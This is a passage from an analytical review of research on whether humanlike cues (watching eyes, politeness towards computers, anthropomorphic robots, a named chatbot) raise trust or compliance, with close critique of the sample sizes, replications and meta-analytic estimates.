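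The argument is a good defence of the coffee-room result, since a failed dictator game is not a failed replication of an honesty box. But it also implies that eyes should work better in the field, and field results since then have been poor. In *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, Manesi and Pollet (2017) dropped 540 "lost" letters that looked stamped in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, some with eyes printed on the envelope and others with flowers or no picture. People who found them had no reason to suspect a study. Across the three experiments combined, eyes made no significant difference to how many letters came back. Even if half the letters had carried eyes, though, the project would have had 80% power only for differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

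In *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018) observed 114 medical students washing their hands before examining a practice patient. Above the basin was a picture of a tree, a pair of eyes or a CCTV camera, and an assistant secretly recorded how well each student washed. The students washed for about 20 seconds on average, half the recommended minimum, and neither the eyes nor the camera made a significant difference. The eyes and tree groups had only 71 students combined, which gives 80% power for an effect of about d = 0.67, though Koornneef and colleagues deny that the study was too small. Two other people were also in the room, so the study doesn't fully meet Nettle's conditions.

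Oda (2019), in *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?*, also thinks that real bystanders may mask the effect of the pictures. In a Japanese tavern, Oda and a colleague found that eyes on a collection box had more effect when fewer customers were nearby. But the newer field experiments Oda lists are not encouraging. Besides the letters and the hand-washing, they include a study of campus collection boxes in which eyes had a negative effect and a museum study in which they had a positive one.

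Nettle counts the dog-fouling campaign as a success, while Dear and colleagues count it as a slight failure. Fouling fell by 44% to 50% both where the posters hung and in neighbouring areas without them. The posters may have had no effect, or they may have reduced fouling in the neighbouring areas too. They also carried the words "We're Watching You", so the campaign could not isolate the effect of the eyes.

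Northover and Dear measured different behaviour, so their results don't contradict each other, but it is less clear why the results differ. Dear and colleagues point to the kind of behaviour and Nettle to the setting. These explanations are hard to tell apart because researchers have mostly studied generosity in games and littering in public places. The findings that could separate them support neither, since eyes had no clear effect on lying, which is antisocial, and no consistent effect on generosity in the field. Wang and colleagues found that neither the behaviour measured nor the type of experiment significantly changed the effect, although this kind of test can easily miss a real difference.

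Koornneef and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for the positive field results. A picture of eyes in a cafeteria or car park may lead people to think that someone is checking, or remind them of the rule. They would then be responding to information, without needing an automatic reaction to eyes. This explanation fits littering and the bicycle-theft signs, which carried a police logo, better than it fits a dictator game.

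Wang and colleagues found a small overall average effect, with g = 0.117 for how much people did something and a log odds ratio of 0.231 for whether they did it. The second figure would raise the share of people who act from 40% to about 46%. That seems a reasonable upper guess for a typical picture of eyes, though the effect on littering may be larger. A two-group experiment would need about 1,150 people per group to detect an effect of 0.117 reliably, and few of the studies behind the average can have been close to that size.

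### A face on a screen

Online experiments are the closest match to a static face on a screen, and almost all of them found no effect. They include *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) and two other studies that Oda lists as finding no benefit. *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (2026) also found no reliable effect on how fairly people bargained online. If the insurer from the earlier example put a static portrait of Nora, looking at the customer, beside an ordinary web form, the best guess is that behaviour would change by about d = 0.1 or less.

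Nettle's objection partly applies here too. People in paid online studies know that researchers will see their answers, whereas a customer alone at home does not think of the purchase as an experiment. A company could test pictures of eyes on its own website with thousands of customers, and the result would deserve more weight than one from another dictator game.

The watching eyes theory predicts more careful behaviour, not more trust, so even a strong effect would not support the usual worry about humanlike cues. Customers who felt watched might answer a health question more honestly, or they might leave it blank. Some people resent the eyes. In *Watching Eyes at Home* (2026), a study of household recycling, three residents returned the materials because they saw the eyes as an attempt to monitor them, although taking part was voluntary and anonymous.

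Experiments with silent pictures, such as the eyes above the honesty box, cannot show how people will respond to a face that talks. Unlike a picture, an avatar can make a request, wait for an answer and respond to a refusal, and people may comply out of politeness or because its advice sounds sensible. Users may also be right to feel observed, since the company can keep the conversation whether or not the system has a face.

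## Politeness towards computers

Even a plain desktop computer of the 1990s could ask its user a question and react to the answer. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that this is enough to make people treat a computer like a person. According to their theory, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), people apply social rules such as politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotypes to machines without thinking, even though they know that machines have no feelings. Much of the research on humanlike cues builds on this theory.

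Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), trace politeness towards computers to evolution. They argue that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell people from imitations. They claim that everyone responds like this, including technology experts, and that people can suppress the response only with effort. They distinguish it from anthropomorphism, by which they mean a mistaken belief that an object is human. Nass and Youngme Moon later called the process mindlessness. In their account, a few cues, such as words on a screen or a role that a person would normally fill, trigger a familiar social script, and people stop paying attention to the signs that they are using a machine.

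### The experiment

The theory's best-known experiment tests whether people apply a rule of manners to computers. A guest who found dinner mediocre will tell the cook it was lovely but tell a friend the truth. If people treat computers the same way, they should rate a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the rating than when another one does.

Each participant used a text-only computer that presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much the participant already knew about each. Participants then took a 12-question test. The computer went through the answers, marked eight correct whatever the participant had chosen, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on about twenty adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Some did this on the same computer, some on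 an identical one elsewhere and some on paper.

People who answered on the same computer they were rating gave the most favorable ratings. Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite rather than frank. Reeves and Nass report the same pattern when the computers spoke instead of showing text.

Reeves and Nass give a good reason to doubt that participants were sparing the programmer's feelings. Participants assumed that one person had programmed both computers, so politeness to the programmer should have raised the ratings on both. Reeves and Nass's argument that the politeness was unconscious is weaker. All the participants denied having changed their ratings to be polite, but people who had not been polite would have said the same.

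The main problem is the small sample, with only ten students per group in the published version of the experiment. The average rating was 5.6 when students answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one, a difference of d = 1.6 with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.6. With ten people per group, an effect has to exceed d = 0.94 to reach significance, so the study could only have produced a very large effect or a null result. The finding about variation is also less reliable than it looks, because the test treated each adjective as a separate case although the same few students had rated all of them.

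### A direct replication

Heyselaar (2023) describes the first direct replication in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She tested 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, most of them women in their early twenties. She followed the original scripts, with the same sequence of facts, test and self-praise, and had participants rate 21 adjectives on a scale from 1 to 9. Seventy-four participants gave their ratings on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room. She left out the paper condition because paper differs from a screen in other ways.

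Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7 (d = −0.03), and their answers varied about equally. The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original's size but not a small one. The study had only about 21% power to detect d = 0.2. Heyselaar published her data and analysis scripts but does not mention preregistration.

She also raises the problem that people now expect computers to share data, so students who moved next door may have assumed that the first computer would receive their ratings, and been polite on both. Both averages are close to the 5.6 that the original students gave on the same computer, which fits this explanation. But Dutch students in 2022 may also have liked the session more than Stanford students did thirty years earlier. A group that gave its ratings on paper would have helped to settle this.

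### Websites, phones and robots

Other researchers have tested the same idea with different devices. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website that asked for the ratings, and Carolus and colleagues (2018) used smartphones.

In a 2020 study by Leichtmann and Nitsch, 107 students at a German military university chatted for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Then Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet read out questions about Pepper, and the students answered aloud.

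| Experiment | Device | Participants | Same device compared with another of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Desktop computer | 10 per group | d = 1.6 |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Desktop computer and website | 72 in four groups | No significant effect of the computer; d = 0.49 for the website (0.02 to 0.96) |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 in three groups | No significant difference |
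| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | About 36 per group | d = 0.41 for liking (−0.07 to 0.88), 0.07 for the conversation |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 74 and 58 | d = −0.03 |

Students liked Pepper somewhat more when it asked the questions itself than when the other robot did, but the difference was not significant. They liked Pepper no more when it asked than when the tablet did (d = −0.06), although people should feel even less need to be polite when answering a tablet than when answering another robot. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists this experiment as the only replication of the politeness study and records it as failed. That verdict is fair if the claim is an effect of 1.6, but groups of 36 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 or more. The chat was also about pets and favourite colours, so students may have had nothing unpleasant to hide.

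The website and smartphone experiments are weaker evidence than their citations suggest. Heyselaar lists both as replications of the CASA effect, and Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, also count the smartphone study as support. But switching to another computer or another phone of the same kind made no significant difference in either experiment. The support comes from other comparisons. Ratings differed depending on which website asked for them, and people rated the test phone less kindly when they answered on their own phones.

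### Did the effect fade, or was it never there?

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and praised itself was a novelty, but by 2022 it no longer was. She points to a study in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. If she is right, today's chatbots will lose their social effect too. The original theory would also be wrong, since Reeves and Nass insisted that experience makes no difference.

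A simpler explanation is that the original effect was very small or did not exist, and that the large difference arose by chance because each group had only ten students. This explanation doesn't require people to have changed over thirty years. It also proved right for many priming effects, whose defenders likewise appealed to unknown conditions when replications failed.

Two findings count against the familiarity explanation. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 people who had never used a handheld computer tried either one of these or a smartphone. They made fewer positive and more negative comments when the device was present, which is the opposite of politeness. The robot was also new to most of the German students, only five of whom had been in a robot experiment before, yet it produced no clear politeness effect.

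In *The Media Equation and team formation*, Johnson and Gardner (2007) argue that experience strengthens social responses to computers because practised users respond automatically. In their earlier work, flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. In the 2007 experiment, experienced users teamed with a computer rated its information lower and moved their own answers away from it. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response because people can be especially hard on a bad member of their own group. But Nass and colleagues had counted *higher* ratings of a computer teammate as support for the media equation, and if both results support the theory, it predicts very little. The experiment is also weak evidence about experience because it had only 60 students, split across three conditions and two levels of experience.

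Heyselaar's reading of the literature has a similar flaw. She treats a robot in 2016 as new and robots in 2021 as familiar, and she made these judgements after the results were known. Her example of a familiar "text-based chatbot" from 2003 was a set of web and telephone surveys. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added humanlike cues to the surveys to see whether people would describe themselves more flatteringly. Across three studies, each with more than 1,000 participants, they found one significant effect, and it was very small.

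The best evidence would come from following the same people as they get used to a device, and *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) came close to this. For 40 days, 25 people talked to an animated exercise coach and then reported how much they had walked, either to the coach or in a plain text window. Both groups were more likely to log in after walking a lot, as if they preferred to report good news. This tendency weakened over time in the text group but grew in the coach group, so the effect did not simply fade with familiarity. However, the sample was tiny, and people may skip both walking and logging in when they are ill or busy.

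In a cleaner test, a random half of the participants would spend a month using a device that nobody had used before. Everyone would then do the tutoring experiment on it, with half of each group giving their ratings on the same device and half on another. If familiarity matters, only the participants new to the device should be polite to it. If the original effect was a fluke, neither group should be. Detecting the difference between the groups would take fewer than 60 people if the newcomers' effect is as large as the original, but more than 3,000 if it is only d = 0.2. Until someone runs this test, the simpler explanation, that the original effect was a fluke, is more likely.

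### Revisions of the theory

Gambino and colleagues propose a different change to the theory. After decades of using interactive machines, people may have learned scripts for dealing with them, and may apply these as mindlessly as the scripts they use with people. Someone used to giving a voice assistant curt commands might do the same with a new chatbot, however humanlike it looks. This is plausible and could explain many null results, but it can be tested only if it specifies in advance which script people will use. The original theory was already vague about when people apply social scripts to machines. Nass and Moon required a machine to have "enough" social cues, and Gambino and colleagues concede that nobody has defined how many that is.

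A more modest revision treats social responses as a matter of degree. Johnson and Gardner review experiments in which people responded socially to a computer, but more strongly when they believed they were dealing with a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people tried harder to impress an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. These experiments varied what people believed they were dealing with, so they do not show what a face or a name adds.

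New work is still counted as support for the theory on thin grounds. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied whether people feel in control of what a computer does on their instructions. People usually underestimate the delay between a deliberate act and its result, and psychologists use this as an indirect sign of feeling in control. In the second of two online experiments, 50 people pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character on the screen moved. Participants underestimated the delay before the voice but not the delay before the movement. When asked directly, however, they said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction.

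Earlier research found a similar pattern when one person instructs another, so Didion and colleagues present their result as further evidence for the theory. But neither experiment included a group that instructed a human. The feeling of control may fade whenever a result is two steps away from the act, even if the intermediate step is only a falling domino. In their first experiment, with 36 people, the gap before the computer's voice did not shorten either. Didion and colleagues also cite work by Obhi and Hall in which acting with a computer did not produce the feeling of control that acting with a person did. They repeat the original politeness finding without mentioning that Heyselaar failed to replicate it.

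### Citing the theory in chatbot research

Chatbot researchers often treat the theory as established. *Talking Past the Machine*, a 2026 paper on dialogue between people and AI, presents unconscious politeness towards computers as fact. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says Reeves and Nass "demonstrated" the theory, and describes users as answering a computer's politeness with their own. However, the computer in the politeness experiment was boastful, not polite.

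One failed replication does not refute a theory that Reeves and Nass based on 35 studies, and Heyselaar calls for direct replications of the other studies. Her null result also concerns a silent text tutor, whereas a modern chatbot holds a fluent conversation, which gives people much more reason to treat it socially. Each chatbot study therefore has to test the theory rather than assume it.

Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about humanlike cues, because the experiment varied which computer asked the questions, not how human it seemed. Reeves and Nass found that voices made people no more polite than text did. If a few words on a screen trigger the full social response, giving the insurer's chatbot Nora a face should add almost nothing. Researchers who cite the theory to predict that a face will raise trust also assume that more cues produce a stronger response.

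If people are polite to chatbots, the questionnaires in these studies may partly measure politeness rather than trust. Suppose the chatbot Nora asks customers at the end of the chat how much they trust her, and customers are politer to a drawn face than to a gear icon. The face will then raise reported trust even if it doesn't make anyone trust Nora more. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning half the participants to answer on a separate page that doesn't come from the chatbot. Online studies can recruit enough people to detect even a small politeness effect. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), which studied politeness between people and AI systems, had 1,684 participants.

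## Robots with human features

The text tutor in the politeness experiment had almost no humanlike cues, but a robot can have a head, a gaze that follows the user, gesturing arms and a voice, so such cues are much more likely to work in robots. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of these features, with about 6,000 participants. Their estimates are probably high, since later work suggests smaller effects.

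| Outcome or type of cue | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 |
| Trust | 0.73 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.24) |
| Social behaviour | 0.38 |
| Task performance | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Human name or description alone | 0.05 |

If the effect on trust is 0.73, a randomly chosen person who met the more humanlike robot will trust it more than a randomly chosen person who met the less humanlike one about 70% of the time. The interval is very wide, from 56% to 81%. The effect on social behaviour is about half as large, and people worked no better with humanlike robots than with others. We would expect this pattern if humanlike features affect attitudes more than actions.

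The result for names matters most for chatbots, because a name is the easiest humanlike cue for companies to add. An effect of 0.05 is so small that an experiment would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it reliably. Naming the insurer's chatbot "Nora" and changing nothing else would probably have no visible effect on customers.

### What the average leaves out

Results vary widely across the studies behind the overall figure of 0.50, and 88% of that variation (I-squared) comes from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The average study had about 77 participants. If a typical study split them into two groups, an I-squared of 88% implies that the true effects of different designs range from roughly −0.7 to 1.7. The range is narrower if participants usually met both robots, but it probably still includes zero. So some humanlike features work very well and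 others do nothing or backfire, and a designer can't tell from the average which features will help.

Roesler and colleagues also excluded studies of the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people like robots more as robots become more humanlike, until a robot looks almost human and repels them. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, another meta-analysis, covers 49 such studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 ratings of robots. If the hypothesis is right, excluding these studies removed many of the designs most likely to repel people, and the figure of 0.50 applies only to moderately humanlike robots. But the evidence for the hypothesis is mixed, so it is unclear whether the exclusion raised the average, or by how much.

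Publication bias usually shows up in a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies with weak results are missing, so the remaining small studies show mostly large effects. The plot of Roesler and colleagues' data was skewed in the opposite direction, which counts against the simplest explanation, that journals rejected studies with weak results.

The funnel plot result doesn't count for much, however. *The Funnel Plot is Invalid Because of This Crazy Assumption*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, points out that the method assumes sample size and effect size are unrelated. That assumption could easily fail in robot research. Researchers can show pictures of two very different robots to hundreds of people online, which should produce large effects, but they can bring only a few dozen people into a laboratory to test a subtle change in a real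 robot's gaze. The larger studies would then show larger effects, which could hide publication bias. Trim-and-fill, the correction that Roesler and colleagues used, has the same problem because it relies on the shape of the funnel plot.

### A second estimate for trust

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, looked at trust alone. They pooled 44 results from 4,147 people and found an average correlation of 0.14 to 0.17 between humanlike cues and trust (d = 0.28 to 0.35). The lower estimate counts nine of the results as zero because the original researchers reported them only as non-significant, without a figure. The higher estimate leaves them out.

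Xu and colleagues' estimate is less than half of Roesler and colleagues' 0.73, but the two don't contradict each other, because the interval around 0.73 reaches down to 0.22. Xu and colleagues' estimate is much more precise, and the results it pools vary less, with an I-squared of 42% to 47%, so it is the better guide to how a typical humanlike cue affects reported trust. It doesn't cover trust behaviour, because Xu and colleagues excluded five articles that measured trust by what people did, such as how they allocated resources.

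They also compared types of cue:

| Type of cue | Number of results | Approximate d for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.26 |
| Language | 7 | 0.46 |
| Face and gaze | 6 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

Appearance had the smallest effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that some robots may have fallen into the uncanny valley, that some participants may have trusted a machinelike design because machines seem objective, and that humanlike robots may no longer be a novelty. The last explanation fits poorly with their data, in which the effects on trust were no smaller in recent studies than in older ones. This is also weak evidence against Heyselaar's view that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar.

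The ranking of cues is not very reliable, because the categories contain very different comparisons. Only two of the eight voice experiments used a robot. The others used virtual humans, computer characters and voice assistants. One of the language results, from an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues with 81 participants, compares a robot that made errors with one that made none, which is a test of competence. The same experiment also compared warm with less warm language. Avoiding errors raised trust by about d = 0.70, and warmth raised it by about d = 0.30. Counting the 0.70 as an effect of humanlike language inflates the average for language.

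Other evidence also suggests that competence matters more than appearance. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which a robot's performance correlated with trust at 0.60 and its attributes at 0.45. Those attributes include transparency and predictability as well as humanlike features, so 0.45 is not an estimate for humanlike features alone. How well a machine seems to work is therefore the best place to start when explaining why people rely on it too much.

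Xu and colleagues also found that humanlike cues raised trust more when the robot was physically present, when the sample contained more women and when the participants were not students. These are comparisons between studies that may differ in many other ways, so they don't establish Xu and colleagues' suggestion that women trust humanlike robots more easily than men do.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) contradicts the result for physical presence, reporting larger effects when people interacted with the machine remotely. Ye and Robert (2025) pooled 34 studies and found no significant difference between robots in the room and robots elsewhere, though they looked at anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement rather than trust. Because reviews of overlapping literatures disagree even on whether physical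 presence strengthens or weakens the effects, a designer shouldn't rely on any of them to predict where a cue will work.

### Few replications

A meta-analysis is limited by the quality of its studies, and robot studies are small. Leichtmann and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses on several topics in the field and found the same weaknesses in most of them. In research on robot-assisted cognitive training, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Many articles omitted basic statistics such as means and standard deviations, some used unvalidated questionnaires, and few explained why a feature should affect people.

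Leichtmann and colleagues also cite an estimate that the average effect in a century of social psychology is a correlation of 0.21, or about d = 0.43. That average is probably too high, because it comes from published work. Roesler and colleagues' figure for trust is well above even that average, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. People might respond to a robot's face more strongly than to most things social psychologists have studied, but a few dozen small experiments are not enough to show this.

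The few direct attempts to replicate findings have had mixed results. One team doubted its finding from a study with 42 participants and repeated the study three times, with 140, 200 and 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. In another project, teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested whether a reaction-time effect that appears when two people share a task also appears with a robot partner. The effect replicated. The teams were largely unable to test a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot, because two of the three lost data.

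The two projects show that a robot experiment with 40 people can mislead even the researchers who ran it. They also fit a pattern from psychology, in which basic effects on attention and reaction time have replicated better than social effects. Neither project estimates the effect of a humanlike cue on trust.

Robotics has nothing comparable to the large replication projects on social priming. The IEEE RO-MAN workshop *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024) described the size of the field's replicability problem as still unknown. A follow-up workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, was still working out which findings to repeat, which robots to use and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate. The robots are a real obstacle because a laboratory has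 to obtain the physical machine, which is harder than downloading a psychology questionnaire.

### How much pooled estimates overstate

No such projects exist for robots, so the best available guide comes from psychology, where some effects have been studied in both a meta-analysis and a large replication. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 such pairs. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of them, and on average the effect in the meta-analysis was almost three times as large as in the replication. They also tried three statistical corrections for bias, which hardly helped.

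Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 pairs and defend meta-analysis. They found that effects with larger pooled estimates also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The line that best fits their data predicts a replication effect of 0.80 times the pooled estimate, minus 0.18. Both this line and the simpler rule of dividing by three can be applied to the robot figures:

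| Pooled estimate | Published d | Divided by three | Predicted from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Roesler and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| All outcomes, Roesler and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Social behaviour, Roesler and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trust, Xu and colleagues | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

These are rough guesses, because there are only fifteen pairs, all from psychology rather than robotics, and researchers may prefer to organise large replications of effects they already doubt. Still, it is reasonable to expect a new, large, preregistered experiment to find an effect on trust between 0.05 and 0.4, probably in the lower half of that range. That is far below the published 0.73, but above the average of about zero that independent replications found for social priming.

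The correlation of 0.72 also suggests that the ranking of the effects by size is more reliable than the sizes themselves. If robot research resembles psychology in this respect, humanlike features probably affect trust more than they affect task performance, and a gaze or a gesture probably has a larger effect than a name.

Kvarven and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues disagree about why the gap exists. Publication bias and selective reporting are the obvious explanations. To test them, Lewis and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which journals publish every significant result in the predicted direction and almost nothing else. They removed all such results and averaged the rest. In the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the mean effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of them it was still larger than the replication's. Publication bias of this kind therefore can't explain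 the whole gap. However, the test assumes that the size of a non-significant result doesn't affect whether it is published. If researchers are more willing to publish results that just miss significance than results near zero, the average of the remaining studies is also too high.

Lewis and colleagues think that small details of method explain part of the gap. Two of them repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. Over four more attempts they removed minor differences one by one, and the last attempt gave 0.71. Large replication projects can also miss an effect by using the same materials everywhere. One project tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to have a real one. Nearly all of its 35 sites in nine countries used Muslims as the other group, although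 prejudice against Muslims probably varies a good deal between those countries.

The risk depends on what explains the gap. If publication bias explains it, companies that give their machines human features will get the small effects. If details explain it, a company that tests dozens of faces and gestures on its customers and keeps the best one could get a larger effect than a standard replication would find. The I-squared of 88% is consistent with this possibility, though some of the designs that did best in such tests would do so by chance. The evidence favours small effects for ordinary designs but can't rule out large ones for designs that a company has carefully optimised.

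### How much trust is there to gain?

A different kind of study puts a possible ceiling on the effect. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 experiments in which some people believed that their partner was a machine and others that it was a human. The task and the partner's performance were the same for both groups. A negative figure means a weaker response to the machine:

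| Response | Studies | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Stated trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Disclosure | 9 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Generosity and help | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People rated machines as less likeable and less competent than humans who performed equally well, but took about the same risks with them. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, which covers 327 marketing studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) similarly found that customers rated the machines as colder and less competent than human staff, but their behaviour did not differ significantly. Their conclusion that customers buy from machines as if they were dealing with people is a little too strong,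 because their interval for purchases and similar behaviour towards the company allows a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Most of the studies also asked people to imagine an encounter rather than have one.

Zhou and colleagues' averages imply that if people treated a machine exactly like a person, trust behaviour would rise by only 0.02 and stated trust by 0.11. It is hard to see how humanlike cues could then raise trust by 0.73, as Roesler and colleagues found.

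Many of the machines in these experiments already had humanlike cues, which leaves a gap in the argument. Some looked or sounded the same as the human partner and differed only in what participants believed about them. Such a comparison tests identity framing rather than cues, so it doesn't show how much people would trust a machine without such cues. The difference in likeability was −0.54 in studies where the machine looked different from the human and only −0.06 where the two looked the same, so appearance may well matter for some ratings. However, these studies also used different tasks, and for trust, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent difference between physical and virtual machines, or between those with and without a visible body.

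A human partner isn't necessarily the upper limit either, since people might trust a patient, friendly machine more than they trust a stranger. Although the average difference is small, the results for trust behaviour vary enough to imply true differences from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. In some situations people trust a machine much less than a person, and a humanlike cue could have a larger effect there. In others they trust the machine more, and making it seem human might reduce that advantage.

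The comparison with humans therefore makes large average effects of cues on trust less plausible, but does not rule them out. A better experiment would have three groups. In the insurer's case, one group would get the version with the gear icon, one would get Nora and one would talk to a human employee, all giving the same advice. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the cues, and the third group would show how large that effect is compared with the difference between the gear-icon version and a human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the first of these comparisons with a modern chatbot in ten countries and found no overall effect of humanlike design on trust.

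Gelbrich and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of individual cues by comparing studies. Robots and chatbots with names did better against human staff than those without. For robots, the difference is equivalent to a d of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.05 that Roesler and colleagues found for names and descriptions. Experimenters who name a robot may also give it a better voice or a more suitable job, so the 0.05 deserves more weight. A humanlike appearance helped robots but hurt chatbots, which is another reason to be careful about applying the robot figures to text on a screen.

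The age of the studies also limits all of these estimates. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in early 2024 and found none with generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the machines ran on fixed rules or older forms of machine learning, or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once. Today's chatbots may have closed the remaining gap in stated trust through fluent conversation alone, in which case a face or a name would add even less. Fluency may instead make a machine's humanlike cues more convincing, and the older studies don't provide the evidence to tell which is right.

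Of the behaviours that Zhou and colleagues examined, generosity and help showed the largest gap. People gave machines much less than they gave humans, for example when dividing money. This finding comes from only nine studies, but their results agree fairly well. Humanlike cues have far more room to increase generosity than to increase trust, so an experiment in which a machine asks people for a favour is more likely to show an effect than one that measures trust.

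## Chatbots that ask for a favour

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) tested whether people are more willing to do a chatbot a favour when its wording is humanlike. In the study, a bank's chatbot asked people to answer a survey.

Researchers have combined humanlike chatbot wording with the foot-in-the-door technique, which means making a small request before a larger one. Freedman and Fraser first demonstrated the technique in 1966. They phoned housewives to ask a few questions about household products, and three days later asked whether researchers could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. These women agreed twice as often as women who heard only the large request. The usual explanation is that people like to be consistent, so after helping once, they conclude they must approve of the cause.

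### A survey request from a bank's chatbot

The participants were Germans recruited through Facebook groups. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the study tested humanlike cues, not identity framing. Each participant asked the chatbot whether a debit card would work in the United States. Half got a plain version. The other half got "Alex", which greeted them, asked how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before, responded sympathetically to the answers and called itself "I". Half of each group then had to rate the chat with one to five stars, which was the small request. Finally, the chatbot asked everyone to spend five to seven minutes answering questions. The table shows how many agreed.

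| Wording | No small request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike | 84% | 95% |

After adjusting for age, gender and several attitudes, Adam and colleagues found that humanlike wording multiplied the odds of agreeing by 3.98 (confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.4) and the small request by 2.50 (about 1.0 to 6.2). Both intervals are wide. Adam and colleagues describe people who got the humanlike version as "almost four times as likely to comply", but this confuses odds with probability. If compliance rises from 63% to 84%, people are a third more likely to comply. Averaged over both columns, the wording added about 20 percentage points.

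That would be a large effect if it held up, but agreeing took no extra effort. Participants clicked "yes" or "no", the chat ended either way, and everyone then filled in the researchers' own questionnaire. So the experiment measured whether people say yes to a chatbot, not whether they give it seven minutes of their time. The participants had also already volunteered for a study, which may be why 63% agreed even without any persuasion.

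Random assignment should have made the groups comparable, but later exclusions made this less certain. Adam and colleagues analysed 153 of the 308 people who started. They excluded 97 for failing a check, such as a question about whether the assistant had given its name or asked how they were. Among people who met Alex, those excluded by this question had paid little attention to the chatbot and may also have been the least willing to help it. In the plain group, they were people who wrongly remembered a greeting. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in helpfulness for reasons unrelated to the wording.

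The request also differed, because Alex asked for feedback to improve itself, while the plain version asked for feedback to improve the interaction in general. Some people may simply have found Alex's reason more persuasive.

A worse problem with the foot-in-the-door result is that Adam and colleagues, following earlier studies of the technique, dropped the 22 people who refused to give a star rating. A company that uses the technique can't drop the customers who refuse. If the groups started out equal in size and all 22 would also have refused the survey, about 65% of people who got the small request would have agreed to the survey, compared with about 74% of the others. If half of the 22 would have agreed, the first figure rises to 77%. So the small request may have had no benefit.

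With 153 participants, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 70% to 80%. Adam and colleagues do not mention preregistration, and there is no known independent close replication.

### Does social presence explain it?

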